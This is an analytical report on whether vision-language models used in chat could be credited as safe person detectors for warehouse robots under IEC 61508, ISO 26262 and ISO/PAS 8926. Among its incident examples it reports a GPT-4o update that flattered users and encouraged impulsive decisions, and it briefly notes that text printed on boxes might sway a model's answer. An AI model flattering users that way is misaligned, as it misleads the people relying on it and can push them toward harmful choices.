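*VLM4VLA* found overall that a better VLM does not reliably make a better robot, but its results for nine open models varied between sets of tasks. On Calvin, a simulated set of table-top tasks, models that were better at answering questions about pictures also tended to make better policies. On two other sets, SimplerEnv and Libero, there was no clear relation.

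The models' ranking can change a lot between benchmarks. KosMos-2, the smallest of the nine, came last on Calvin but first on SimplerEnv, where it succeeded in 60.4% of trials. Qwen3-VL-30B, which has about 18 times as many parameters, succeeded in 44.8% there.

Extra training on questions about robots did not improve robot control either. One model improved by 60% on a test of such questions after training on them, but the policy built on it did worse than the policy built on the original model. If training that closely resembles the robot's work can fail to improve control, a good record with homework and restaurant menus is weak evidence of how well a model will control a robot.

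*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) looks for a better predictor by analysing eight of the same VLMs on recordings of robots, before the models have had any robot training. Even if the predictor works well, the evidence comes from robot data, not from the models' record in chat.

A policy's own success rate can also mislead. Chen and Manchester (2026), in *Position*, argue that it cannot show whether the policy understands the physical situation or merely matches the instruction to something similar in its training. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) supports their concern, reporting that policies that had scored well on standard tests failed much more often when, for example, the objects were arranged differently. Trials on real robots confirmed the problem.

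### What does transfer

Pretraining on web data clearly helps robots, even when the model isn't further trained as a robot policy. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-6 Astra, used without robot training, scored 31% on open-ended tasks, compared with 2% for the best public policy, and 30.5% compared with 11% on tasks that tested generalisation. In Yang and Fernando's results, the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B slightly outscored RoboBrain2.5-8B, a model of the same size made for robots.

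These results make it more plausible that a VLM will recognise a person in a warehouse it has never seen, but they do not show how often it will fail to do so. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.5 at the robot tasks, yet it still failed in more than three-quarters of its trials.

An integrator who chooses a model by its average score can also end up with one that does worse in the cases that matter. Qwen3-VL-32B scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter version on ERQA-Plus overall, but lower on questions about identifying objects (84.9% against 89.4%).

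Even a perfect test score would not be enough to show that the failure rate is low enough. If a model answered all 1,766 ERQA-Plus questions correctly, and the questions were a fair sample of the robot's work, the rule for clean records would give an upper limit on its error rate of about one in 590 at 95% confidence, far above the warehouse robot's one in 36 million. By the same rule, a perfect score on the 150 clips of collisions with a person in one of Wang and colleagues' tasks would give an upper limit of 2% on the miss rate.

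Some of the most relevant improvements also come from changing the model. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), states that the model is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash and was trained on additional datasets on reasoning for robots. It reports significant gains in monitoring human safety. Jindal and colleagues trained a Google robotics model on only 200 additional examples, and it then broke a robot's stated limits less often than any of the major models they compared. Both results are good for robot safety, but the improved models are different elements from the ones with the long record in chat. Gains that bring the conditions closer together therefore weaken the second premise in these cases.

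### Four uses that come closer

Some uses of VLMs outside robotics resemble a robot's work much more than homework does. The table compares four of these uses with the first four premises, for a robot like the one in the warehouse. It leaves out the fifth premise because nobody can tell whether failures were rare without counting them.

| Use | 1. Large scale | 2. Same element | 3. Similar conditions | 4. Failures noticed |
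|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live camera help for blind people | Possible | Possible | Partly: similar pictures, no fixed deadline | Unlikely |
| Smart glasses | Possible | Possible | Partly: similar pictures, different questions | Possible |
| Labelling warehouse images | Unlikely | Yes, with the same setup | Mostly: same pictures and question, no deadline | Only with thorough checks |
| Driver assistance | Possible | Unlikely | Partly: similar question and deadline, different pictures | Possible |

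A blind person who points a phone at a corridor and asks what is ahead produces pictures much like a robot's. The camera moves, the framing is poor and nobody has chosen the scene because it photographs well. Like the robot, the person may act on the answer. But a cane, a guide dog or the sound of footsteps gives the person an independent warning that the warehouse robot lacks. If the model fails to mention someone standing quietly to one side, the user may never find out, so this use supports the third premise more than the fourth.

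People wearing smart glasses can usually see what the model missed, so they have little reason to ask it whether a person is in front of them. They are more likely to ask about a sign or a plant. Pictures from the glasses, including those where the wearer's hands block the view, would be useful for a humanoid with a camera in its head, but less so for a robot with a camera at knee height. Jindal and colleagues point out that glasses and robots both tend to need fast models that run on the device, so the two could one day share the same small model, which would support the second premise.

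Labelling warehouse images comes closest to meeting the third premise. Suppose a company runs the robot's exact VLM over stored recordings from the robot's own camera and has it mark every frame with a person in the path. The pictures, prompt and weights are the same as in the robot, and only the deadline and the consequences of an error are missing. The integrator can test the response time separately. However, the dangerous failures are among the frames labelled "no person", which staff have the least reason to check. The evidence also comes from only one company's recordings, so it is more relevant but lacks the huge numbers that made the original argument attractive. Pictures from fixed ceiling cameras would be less useful, because people look different from above.

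Driver assistance resembles the robot's task in most respects except the images. A VLM that warns of pedestrians also has to detect people from a moving camera, in time for someone to brake. But most of those pedestrians would be upright and many metres away, whereas the warehouse robot has to detect a person kneeling behind a pallet two metres ahead. A carmaker would probably also retrain or compress the model to fit the car's computer, which would make the second premise false.

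Google's model card for ER 2 tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work, such as transportation, or in any other setting where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death or injury. This excludes the warehouse robot that relies on the VLM alone. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which covers the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5, similarly describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". If customers follow these terms, ER 2 will not build up a record in the work where a robot maker would most want one.

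## Whether failures would have been noticed and recorded

The fourth premise is that somebody would have noticed and recorded dangerous failures. Annex D of IEC 61508 lets a claimant combine experience from several sites only if there is an effective system for reporting and documenting failures. Its formulas also assume an adequate mechanism for detecting any failure that occurs. Ladkin, in the message that Loebl quotes, also requires the record of past use to be truthful.

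### How under-reporting changes the numbers

Suppose each dangerous failure has the same probability r of reaching the record, independently of the others. If failures follow a Poisson process with rate λ, the recorded failures follow one with rate rλ. The rule for clean records gives an upper limit on rλ, which the claimant has to divide by r to get a limit on λ. If one failure in a thousand reaches the record, ten reports imply about 10,000 failures, with an upper limit of about 17,000 at 95% confidence.

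The warehouse robot needs a record of 108 million demands without a miss. If users report only one in every thousand misses, the model may have missed up to 3,000 people in 108 million demands even though no one reported a miss. That is one miss in 36,000 demands, a thousand times the SIL 2 limit. To make up for the unreported misses, the record would have to cover 108 billion demands. At the 36 million pictures a week estimated earlier for ChatGPT, that would take more than 57 years instead of three weeks.

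If only half of all misses are recorded, the claimant can compensate with twice as much use. But the claimant has to know r, the share of misses that are recorded, and measuring it takes a lot of testing. Auditors would have to find misses without the users' help and then check how many of them users had reported. If the model misses one person in a million, finding 100 misses takes about 100 million pictures of people. That would be a direct test of the model almost as large as SIL 2 requires, so the auditors would no longer need the users' reports.

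The assumption that r is the same for every failure is also doubtful. A person half hidden in shadow is hard for both the model and the user to see, so users are probably least likely to report the kind of miss that matters most for the robot.

### What counts as dangerous

IEC notes that a failure can be safety critical in one context and not in another. Suppose a model captions a holiday photo "an empty beach at sunset" and leaves out a walker at the edge of the frame. The user may be happy with the caption, but missing a person in the warehouse is a dangerous failure. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), a diary study of blind and low-vision people, found that an image-describing app sometimes gave wrong medication doses, such as 100 mg for 200 mg. That error could hurt the user but has no bearing on whether a robot stops.

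A chatbot's log contains pictures, questions, answers and occasional ratings, but no entry for "missed a person in the robot's path". To add that entry, someone would have to decide whether each picture shows a person in a robot's path, but most of the pictures involve no robot. Counting the visible people whom answers leave out would not work either, because a correct answer about a dog's breed doesn't need to mention the dog's owner.

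A provider could run the old pictures through the model again with the robot's question. This might be a useful test, but it would be a new one, and someone would still have to label the pictures.

### What users notice and report

Few users press the rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers in the sample rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a "love" reaction, which records praise rather than failure. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of 526 ChatGPT users, about a third of those who explained why they gave no ratings did not know they could, and another quarter lacked the time or interest.

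These percentages are shares of all answers, so they are not estimates of r. Annoyed users may well rate more often than satisfied ones. Nam and colleagues also analysed what developers typed next and found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns, so people complain far more often than they press a button. But they warn that such signals measure the user's perception, and a user can be satisfied with an answer that is subtly wrong.

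Users can miss factual errors in a model's answers. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and found 12 answers containing factual claims, nine of which had at least one error. In two cases the user had preferred the option with the most mistakes. Łajewska and Spina (2024), in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, found that users' satisfaction was mostly associated with an answer's diversity, not its factual correctness. Users also detected incomplete answers more easily than they detected that a question had no answer. This is mildly encouraging, because a model that fails to mention a person has given an incomplete answer, but the study used text answers, not descriptions of pictures.

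Blind users have more reason than sighted users to ask whether a person is in view, but they have more difficulty catching errors. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an experiment in which blind and low-vision participants identified only half of a food recogniser's errors, even after repeated attempts. In the diary study, the app was accurate when it described pictures, but 34.6% of its follow-up answers about text and graphics contained hallucinations, which were hard to notice.

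An error is recorded only if a user both notices it and reports it, so r is the product of the two probabilities. If half of users notice an error and one in a hundred of those reports it, r is 1 in 200, whereas a rate of one half would be good enough for the calculation above. Filing a support ticket takes more effort than leaving a rating, so customers mostly file tickets about problems that waste their time or money. Few would file one because a caption left out a passer-by.

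### What incident databases leave out

Public databases of AI incidents collect more serious events. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters that an incident must pass. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, and report it, and then the database has to include the report. The biases at each stage multiply, so if one incident in ten passed each filter, the database would contain one in 10,000.

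The beach caption does not pass the first filter because it harmed nobody. Records of real harm are also incomplete. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database relies on media reports, almost all of them in English, and that such data usually reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, finds that large, English-speaking companies are overrepresented.

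A robot accident may also be hard to trace to the robot's VLM. In its main analysis, *Whose Risks Count?* links each incident to the provider and deployer of the whole system, but not to the provider of a component such as a general-purpose model. This suits a study of corporate disclosures, and including component providers did not change its results. But an assessor looking for one VLM's failures needs the link to the component provider.

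### Faults that reached users of Claude and ChatGPT

Providers also run their own evaluations before and after each release, but these can miss faults that affect many people. Three published accounts give unusually detailed evidence of this. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) covers bugs in the systems that serve its Claude models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to its programming assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions.

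| Fault or change | Start | Fix or reversal | Reach | How the company found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | From 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | User reports led to an investigation |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Share not published | Same investigation |
| Errors in choosing Claude's next word | 25 August 2025 | 4 and 12 September | Share not published | Same investigation, then more user reports |
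| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | Rollback began 28 April | Full rollout by 25 April | Early use, feedback and internal signals |
| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Default for two models | User reports |
| Claude Code repeatedly discards its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Sessions left idle for over an hour | User reports |
| Instruction to Claude Code to write less | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Three models | Wider evaluations during the investigation |

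In the 2025 case, users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, by which time the routing error was spreading. The error sent at least one message from about 30% of Claude Code users to the wrong type of server. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public status record, marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

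A much smaller effect would be unacceptable in the robot. Suppose 0.8% of its requests went to the wrong server, and one in a thousand of those caused it to miss a person. At 36 demands an hour, this alone would cause about 290 times as many dangerous failures as SIL 2 allows. Complaints from chat users would probably not have revealed an effect that small.

The same account describes an older bug that is even more relevant to the robot. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that on one type of hardware, its software occasionally dropped the most probable word when set to choose words without randomness. An integrator would want that setting to make the model's output repeatable. If the most probable word is "yes" and the software drops it, the robot may get a "no" and drive on, even though the model's weights worked correctly.

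OpenAI noticed its problem within days, but had misread the evidence before launch. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway because of the positive signals from users. It had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a training signal, which it thinks probably amplified the fault. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Even with that many users, a rare omission from a picture description would not become obvious as quickly as a change of tone.

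### Do large providers monitor more closely than industrial suppliers?

A defender of the argument could reply that this comparison is unfair to AI companies. A sensor maker may hear of a fault only when a customer returns a unit, whereas OpenAI reversed its update for all of ChatGPT in about 24 hours. Anthropic could report that misrouting affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's cloud platform, a level of precision few industrial suppliers could match.

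The reply is right about volume and speed. But Anthropic could count misrouted requests without judging whether any answer was correct, whereas to count missed people it would need to know what was in each picture. Industrial failures are often noticed because of their effects. If a valve stays open and the plant shuts down, an engineer looks for the cause, but nothing comparable draws attention to a bad caption.

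Monitoring has improved, but the 2026 case shows that progress has been slow. After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its production systems. When Claude Code users began to complain in March 2026, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. The bug that discarded earlier reasoning passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed over a week to find its cause. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers cancelled and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. The changes that caused these problems did not affect the interface through which a robot builder would normally call the model.

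The provider's staff cannot freely search its logs. Anthropic explains that privacy controls limit how and when engineers can see conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The controls therefore restrict access to failures that nobody reported. An outside assessor has even less access. For open-weight models on private machines, there may be no log at all.

### What nuclear regulators require of a record

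The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) describes what a usable operating record would contain. Eleven regulators and technical organisations from nine countries agreed on it, and they state that it still applies to robotics and AI in nuclear plants. Most of it concerns systems of the highest safety importance, so it is stricter than a warehouse needs. The table applies its main criteria for operating records to a VLM.

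| Required record | Hosted chat model | Open-weight model on users' machines |
|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration in use | The provider could supply it | Mostly unknown |
| Number and types of demands | Pictures countable, people in a robot's path not | Unknown |
| Date, description and severity of each error | Only for errors that someone noticed, with severity judged for chat | Scattered public reports |
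| As much data as possible to reproduce a safety-related event | Possible if the provider kept the picture and may open it | Only if the user shares it |
| Releases, faults fixed and problems pending | Partly public | Files public, known problems less so |
| Evidence that data collection omitted no safety-significant fault | Missing | Missing |

The regulators note that records of existing software are often inadequate, and that plants have traditionally kept operating records for their control systems only when something went wrong. A chat provider that also logs successful requests has an advantage here.

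The last row is the hardest to satisfy because the claimant has to show that nothing important is missing, and a lack of complaints does not show that. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software also requires the claimant to identify the criteria for collecting data and show that they suit the safety property, but chat providers chose their criteria to improve a product. The regulators generally expect no credit from non-safety applications unless very stringent conditions hold. Where they do allow credit, it counts only as the kind of evidence a factory or site test would give, not as proof of good design.

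An assessor at SIL 2 could reasonably accept a measured reporting rate instead of proof that the record is complete. But none of the user studies above measured how often users report that a model missed a person in a picture.

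## Qualifying an existing software component under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 also lets car makers reuse software that has no operating record. Qualification under clause 12 of Part 8 requires specifying what the component must do and testing it against that specification. Even a component with a billion users can fail to qualify. For a VLM, this route avoids the problem of missing records, but the integrator has to state exactly what the model should do.

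Clause 12 sets requirements for specifying the qualification and verifying it, while the analysis of field data belongs to the proven-in-use argument in clause 14. Clause 11 of Part 8 includes the heading "Increased confidence from use", but it covers software tools that engineers use to build the product, such as compilers, whereas the warehouse robot's VLM is part of the product. Ahmann (2026), in *Open Source for Safety-Critical Systems*, considers tool qualification questionable for software that runs in the device.

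### What the specification has to contain

*Approaches on Assessing Safe Usage of Linux* (Stewart, 2026) lists what safety standards generally expect an integrator to know about a reused component. The table applies the main items to the warehouse robot's VLM.

| Item | What the integrator could supply |
|---|---|
| Unique identification | A checksum of the weights, plus the versions of the surrounding software |
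| Intended use and instructions for integration | One picture from a named camera, one fixed prompt, one word in reply |
| Interfaces, dependencies and shared resources | Picture format, processor, memory and software libraries |
| Requirements for normal operation | Distance, lighting and response time, but "person" only in part |
| Behaviour under anomalous conditions | Measurable for an overloaded computer, mostly unknown for unusual pictures |
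| Known bugs and workarounds | General warnings from the developer |
| Test results that cover the requirements | Nothing yet, so the integrator has to run the tests |

Stewart's examples of anomalous conditions are low memory and too little processor time. An integrator can test both by overloading the robot's computer. A watchdog, a simple timer that stops the robot when no answer arrives in time, would handle most of the resulting failures.

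Unusual pictures are harder to handle. Many conventional components return an error code when their input makes no sense, but a VLM told to answer "yes" or "no" will normally do so even if mud covers the lens. A "no" could therefore mean that the aisle is empty or that the model could not interpret the picture. NVIDIA's warning about low light and motion blur is useful, but it does not specify how dark is too dark or how often the model fails in such conditions.

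### Specifying what counts as a person

An integrator might begin with a requirement like this one, which uses invented numbers: the model answers "yes" within 300 milliseconds if a person is within five metres and in the strip of floor the robot is about to cross, at least 30% of the person's body is visible, and the light is at least 50 lux. Even with these numbers, the requirement doesn't specify whether a worker on a forklift or an arm reaching out from behind a shelf counts as a person, or how to measure the visible percentage of someone carrying a large box.

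Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, discuss this problem for machine learning in general. The standard assumes that engineers fully specify a component's behaviour and can check each step of the design against the specification. A training set is always incomplete, so it can't replace that specification. The paper also draws on an earlier argument that pedestrian recognition may be impossible to specify fully, because people understand such categories partly through examples. If so, better documentation from the model's developer would not solve the problem.

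Salay and colleagues recommend relaxing the requirement for a complete specification and using partial ones where possible. For example, a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall lets a program discard some false detections. The warehouse robot needs rules that reveal when the model misses a person. One rule could be that if the model answers "yes" to a picture, it must also answer "yes" to a mirrored or slightly darker copy. A computer could check this on millions of pictures without anybody labelling them. But a model that consistently misses people crouching behind pallets would pass, because it would give the same wrong answer each time.

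The integrator can also specify the data. Salay and colleagues propose writing requirements for the training and test sets and using coverage of those requirements as a substitute for completeness. An integrator working with a finished VLM can apply this only to the test images.

### What covering the specification with tests would mean

For ordinary software, engineers often measure how much of the code their tests have executed. The strictest common measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Stewart cites it as an example of what standards may expect for highly critical requirements. MC/DC makes little sense for a VLM, which runs nearly the same code on every picture.

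Coverage of scenes is more informative. In the earlier example, scenes are sorted by five properties with four levels each, and sixteen well-chosen pictures can include every pair of levels from two different properties. This is full pairwise coverage, but a model that passes all 16 could still have a miss rate of up to 17% at 95% confidence. If it passed a test with one picture for each of the 1,024 combinations, that limit would fall only to about one in 340, even if the pictures were a fair sample of the robot's work.

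The evidence needed also depends on the form of the requirement. If the model must detect every person who meets the description, no number of tests can confirm that it does, and one miss shows that it doesn't. Salay and colleagues warn that a trained model seldom gets all of its test data right, so an assessor must assume that it will sometimes fail. If the requirement instead permits one miss in 36 million, the integrator again needs the 108 million demands without a miss from the earlier calculation. Clause 12 therefore lets the integrator qualify the model without a history of use, but the integrator still needs evidence that it rarely misses people.

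Some established test methods work for trained networks. Salay and colleagues reviewed the 75 software techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262, including 34 that apply to individual units. Methods that treat the component as a closed box generally carry over, such as testing at the edges of the permitted range. For the robot, that would mean testing with many pictures of people at exactly five metres. A code walk-through would need adapting, and a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a trained network.

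### The classification in ISO/PAS 8926

Clause 12 was difficult to apply to large programs long before anyone proposed a VLM for a robot. Ahmann describes it as a route for less complex software and identifies ISO/PAS 8926, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (2024), as an interim solution for complex software that is being incorporated into the third edition of ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8926 covers existing software that was not developed specifically for the project and does not conform to ISO 26262. An open-weight VLM fits this description, although both documents apply to robots only by analogy.

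The integrator starts from the system that will use the software, assigns safety requirements to the existing element, and examines its interfaces, timing, hardware and configuration. Functions that the system does not need must be absent or must not interfere with safety. In an ordinary program, a build setting may remove them. A VLM's unneeded skills share weights with the needed one, so the integrator cannot remove them and would have to test, for example, whether text printed on a box can change the model's answer.

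Next comes a rating for provenance, which reflects how likely the development process was to leave systematic faults in the software:

- P1 requires evidence of a process that follows a suitable standard, such as ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 for software life cycles or IEC 61508.
- P2 applies when the evidence falls short of P1 but the gaps are acceptable, because the resulting risk is low enough or the integrator can mitigate it.
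- P3 covers everything else.

The integrator then chooses measures of complexity, justifies the choice, and applies them. This gives a rating for how hard it would be to find systematic faults:

- C1 means that none of the measures indicates high complexity.
- C2 means that some do, but that the risk is low enough in the intended system, or high but manageable.
- C3 again covers everything else.

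The two ratings together determine what happens next.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Class I | Class I | Class II |
| C2 | Class II | Class II | Class II |
| C3 | Class II | Class II | Not recommended |

In Class I, the integrator follows clause 12 directly. In Class II, the integrator plans additional work to evaluate whether the software is suitable and to verify its use. P2 with C1 becomes Class II if closing the process gaps takes extra safety activities, and P1 with C2 may become Class I if the development evidence suggests that the risk from complexity is low. An element with requirements at several ASILs can be in Class I only if the highest of them applies to the whole element.

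### Classifying the warehouse VLM twice

Suppose first that the integrator has downloaded an open-weight model with a short description of its training. Nothing shows which development standard the developer followed, how people checked the training data, or what happened to faults found before release. ISO advises starting from a conservative judgement when the uncertainty is unclear, so the model is rated P3. The model is also the robot's only means of detecting people, and nobody can trace why it answers "no" to a given picture. If the integrator cannot make that complexity manageable, the model is also rated C3. P3 with C3 is the only combination that ISO does not recommend for functional safety use.

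Now suppose the developer opens its records to the assessor. They show where the pictures came from, who labelled them, which tests each version had to pass, and how the developer handled reported faults. The assessor finds gaps but judges them acceptable, so the provenance rating improves to P2. With complexity still at C3, the component is now in Class II. Even full P1 evidence would not improve the class at C3.

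The paperwork makes a large difference even though the weights are identical in both cases. According to ISO, the table balances the faults that complexity is likely to cause against the ability of a good process to prevent them and of later checks to find them. This is sensible for conventional software, where reviews and tests during development remove faults one by one, but less convincing for a VLM. Salay and colleagues point out that training is not a verification process. It fits the model to the training set, whether or not that set contains enough images of people crouching in dim aisles.

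A strict assessor could therefore refuse P2 even to a developer with excellent records. The developer optimised the model for general questions about pictures and probably never had a requirement to detect people in a robot's path. The missing requirement is a gap in the process, and P2 is justified only if the integrator can show that this gap carries little risk or can be mitigated. The warehouse robot relies on the VLM alone, so mitigating the gap would mostly mean running the large test campaign that the integrator hoped to avoid.

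An independent safeguard can also move a model out of the "not recommended" cell. C2 depends on the intended system as well as the software, so a safeguard can make high complexity manageable. Salay and colleagues suggest redundant pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, whose disagreement can reveal a failure. If two detectors each missed one person in 6,000, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same person only once in 36 million. In practice, their misses are not fully independent, because a person almost entirely hidden behind a pallet is hard for both to detect. A certified laser scanner would be a stronger safeguard because it does not interpret pictures. With C2, even an undocumented model is in Class II, but a robot with such a scanner hardly needs safety credit for the VLM.

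Class II is not approval either. If the available design information is insufficient, the integrator has to analyse the architecture retrospectively and identify its parts. In a VLM, the integrator can easily identify the vision encoder, projector and language model, but not smaller parts within them. Researchers may find groups of weights with recognisable functions, but Salay and colleagues warn that such structure emerges during training and can change arbitrarily after retraining on slightly different data.

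The warehouse robot at least uses the VLM to answer only one narrow question, with ordinary code around it. A robot policy that turns images directly into movements has no such division. Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage such end-to-end designs, because the standard depends on a stable hierarchy of components that assessors can understand separately.

### Do complexity measures say anything about trained weights?

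ISO names lines of code and cyclomatic complexity as possible measures. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program. A function without branches has a value of 1, and each simple yes-or-no decision adds 1.

A VLM can look simple by these measures. The program that runs it mostly repeats the same few operations in each layer, so it can be short and contain few decision points. An integrator who used only these measures might rate it C1, which, combined with P2, would put a network of 2.4 billion weights in Class I.

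Complexity measures are meant to indicate how hard faults are to find, not whether software is correct. A braking program with a wrong constant has the same cyclomatic complexity as one with the right constant, but an engineer who reads a short braking program has a good chance of noticing the error. Reading the short program that runs a VLM reveals nothing about whether the model will miss someone in a dark coat. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would make the model useless without changing either measure.

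The number of weights indicates size better, but it has the same limitation. Qualitative measures, which ISO also allows, are more suitable. *Resilient Safety Analysis and Qualification* (Stoppa, 2025) ranks software partly by its internal states. A function that keeps no memory between calls can get high confidence, while interacting parts that each have their own states get low confidence. The warehouse VLM receives one picture and a fixed prompt and keeps neither after the call, so by this test it counts as a simple function.

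Stoppa's other questions lead to a different answer. They concern whether an engineer can explain what a component does, how it does it, and what outputs to expect. An engineer can explain the VLM's arithmetic but not why it produces "no" for a particular picture. These questions are closer than a count of branches to ISO's definition of complexity, which is the degree to which software is difficult to understand and verify. The answers support a rating of C3 unless the rest of the system makes the risk manageable.

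Treating the weights as configuration data and classifying only the small program would not help much, because ISO defines provenance to include a program's associated data and requires the impact analysis to consider configuration data.

### One version and one configuration

ISO/PAS 8926 applies to the specific version and configuration that the integrator proposes to use. As with proven in use, this includes the whole setup, not just the weights. A developer's test report for the 16-bit version would not cover a 4-bit copy, and changing the prompt would require at least a new impact analysis.

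Linux developers face this problem on a much larger scale. Stewart reports that version 6.13 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, took 63 days and had 2,001 contributors, who made 8.6 changes an hour, or about 13,000 in total. A published VLM, by contrast, does not change until its developer releases a new one.

But when Linux changes, an integrator can often limit the work. Stewart describes checking a security fix against a software bill of materials, a list of what went into a particular build. If the affected source file is not in the product, or the product's configuration cannot reach it, the integrator only has to document this. New weights for a VLM can affect every answer, so the integrator has no comparable way to justify skipping most of the tests.

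### What carries over from Linux

Linux runs on phones, servers and spacecraft, and its supporters have also cited wide use as evidence of safety. Ahmann accepts that Linux has proved itself in many industries but says this does not make it proven in use under ISO 26262, which requires evidence for the same item in a comparable safety context. Even driver-assistance systems that contain Linux use highly customised versions, so their use is not evidence for the same item. Ahmann calls the proven-in-use route "very questionable" for open-source software in general.

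*Qualification of Complex Pre-existing Software for Safety-critical Automotive Systems* reports that qualifying existing software is often so hard that rebuilding it takes less effort. A robot builder could likewise choose to train a small person detector instead of qualifying a VLM. The builder would then control the training data and could leave out functions the robot doesn't need, although specifying what counts as a person would be no easier.

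Stewart describes a group of volunteer Linux developers who are writing the missing documentation for existing parts of the kernel. Their testable requirements state the inputs, stored values and hardware that affect each function and the results it should return. The maintainer who knows the code can confirm what it was meant to do. This method does not work for a VLM's weights, because nobody wrote them with an intention that an engineer could recover, so no one can specify what, for example, the thousandth number in the vision encoder's output should be.

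Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux for cars, had the system's mathematical library certified to ASIL B before the whole operating system. A mathematical library is a favourable case because tests can compare its results with known correct values, such as the sine of 0.5. In 2025, Red Hat announced an ASIL B certificate for the complete system, four years after setting out to get one. Red Hat used the route for components developed for assumed requirements, and the certificate covers only specified hardware. The certifier, exida (2026), has since described a more general route for open-source software up to SIL 2 and ASIL B, tailored to how each project develops its code.

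These certificates are the best evidence that assessors can accept software the standards did not anticipate, and SIL 2 is the level the warehouse robot needs. A VLM provider could reasonably hope for a tailored route too, but the Linux assessors had readable source code and maintainers who can explain it. Red Hat also sent many of its kernel maintainers through functional safety training.

Elektrobit, another supplier of car software, avoided relying on the Linux kernel. In *Enhancing automotive HPC safety with Linux*, Schlosser considers it unrealistic to demonstrate the safety of Linux with the usual methods. In Elektrobit's product, a separate supervisor outside the kernel therefore checks every attempt to access a safety application's memory and reports improper ones. According to Elektrobit's announcement in Just Auto, the product received a positive technical assessment for ASIL B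 and SIL 2.

Stoppa's general advice is similarly to qualify only simple components and to use independent redundancy for complex ones. *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, also allows reuse of third-party software that does not meet the standard if it has no safety-related function and cannot interfere with software that has one.

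A robot builder can copy this arrangement, but it works less well when the VLM has to detect people. The supervisor for Linux can check memory accesses against a fixed set of permissions without doing the kernel's job. A similar supervisor could detect that a VLM has crashed, answered late or overwritten another program's memory. But it could detect a wrong "no" from the VLM only by determining whether a person is in the robot's path, and a component that does this reliably could stop the robot without the VLM.

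## Safety element out of context: what a model provider would have to supply

Red Hat obtained its Linux certificate by treating the system as a safety element out of context (SEooC). A supplier develops an SEooC under ISO 26262 for assumed safety requirements, before knowing which vehicle will use it. ZVEI names microcontrollers and communication software as typical examples, because carmakers can reuse them unmodified in many projects.

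The supplier of a safety element out of context (SEooC) must have developed it to meet stated safety requirements and must have evidence that it does. The term doesn't cover every general-purpose product that somebody later builds into a vehicle, so a VLM doesn't qualify just because its developer knew nothing about the warehouse robot. Past use replaces neither the development work nor the evidence, however many users the model has. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), which contains the guidelines to the standard, covers the SEooC in clause 9 and gives an example of a proven-in-use argument separately, in clause 10.

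### From an assumed use to a safety manual

The supplier first assumes how the component will be used. A microcontroller maker might assume that the chip will control a car's brakes and that a second chip will monitor its power supply. The supplier derives safety requirements from these assumptions, gives each one an ASIL, and develops and verifies the component as strictly as that ASIL requires. It puts the evidence into a safety case, an organised argument that the component meets its requirements. It also gives the customer a safety manual that lists the assumed requirements and the assumptions of use, which are the conditions that must hold for the evidence to apply.

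ZVEI's steering lock example is not an SEooC, but it helps explain where such assumptions come from. The software may lock the steering column only when the car is standing still. In their safety analysis, the engineers find that a false speed reading of zero could lock the steering of a moving car. They make the software check each speed message for corruption, and they ask the people responsible for the rest of the car to supply the speed signal at ASIL D. An SEooC supplier has nobody to ask, so it must state the same requirement in the manual as an assumption.

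The integrator then compares the assumed requirements with those of the real system and checks every assumption. If something does not match, the integrator can add a safety measure or choose another component, and has to justify any departure from the manual. ZVEI warns that project teams easily overlook this work. The supplier's promise is also limited. Texas Instruments says that one hardware component, developed as an SEooC, "aids in achieving" ASIL B, but including the component does not by itself bring the car to ASIL B.

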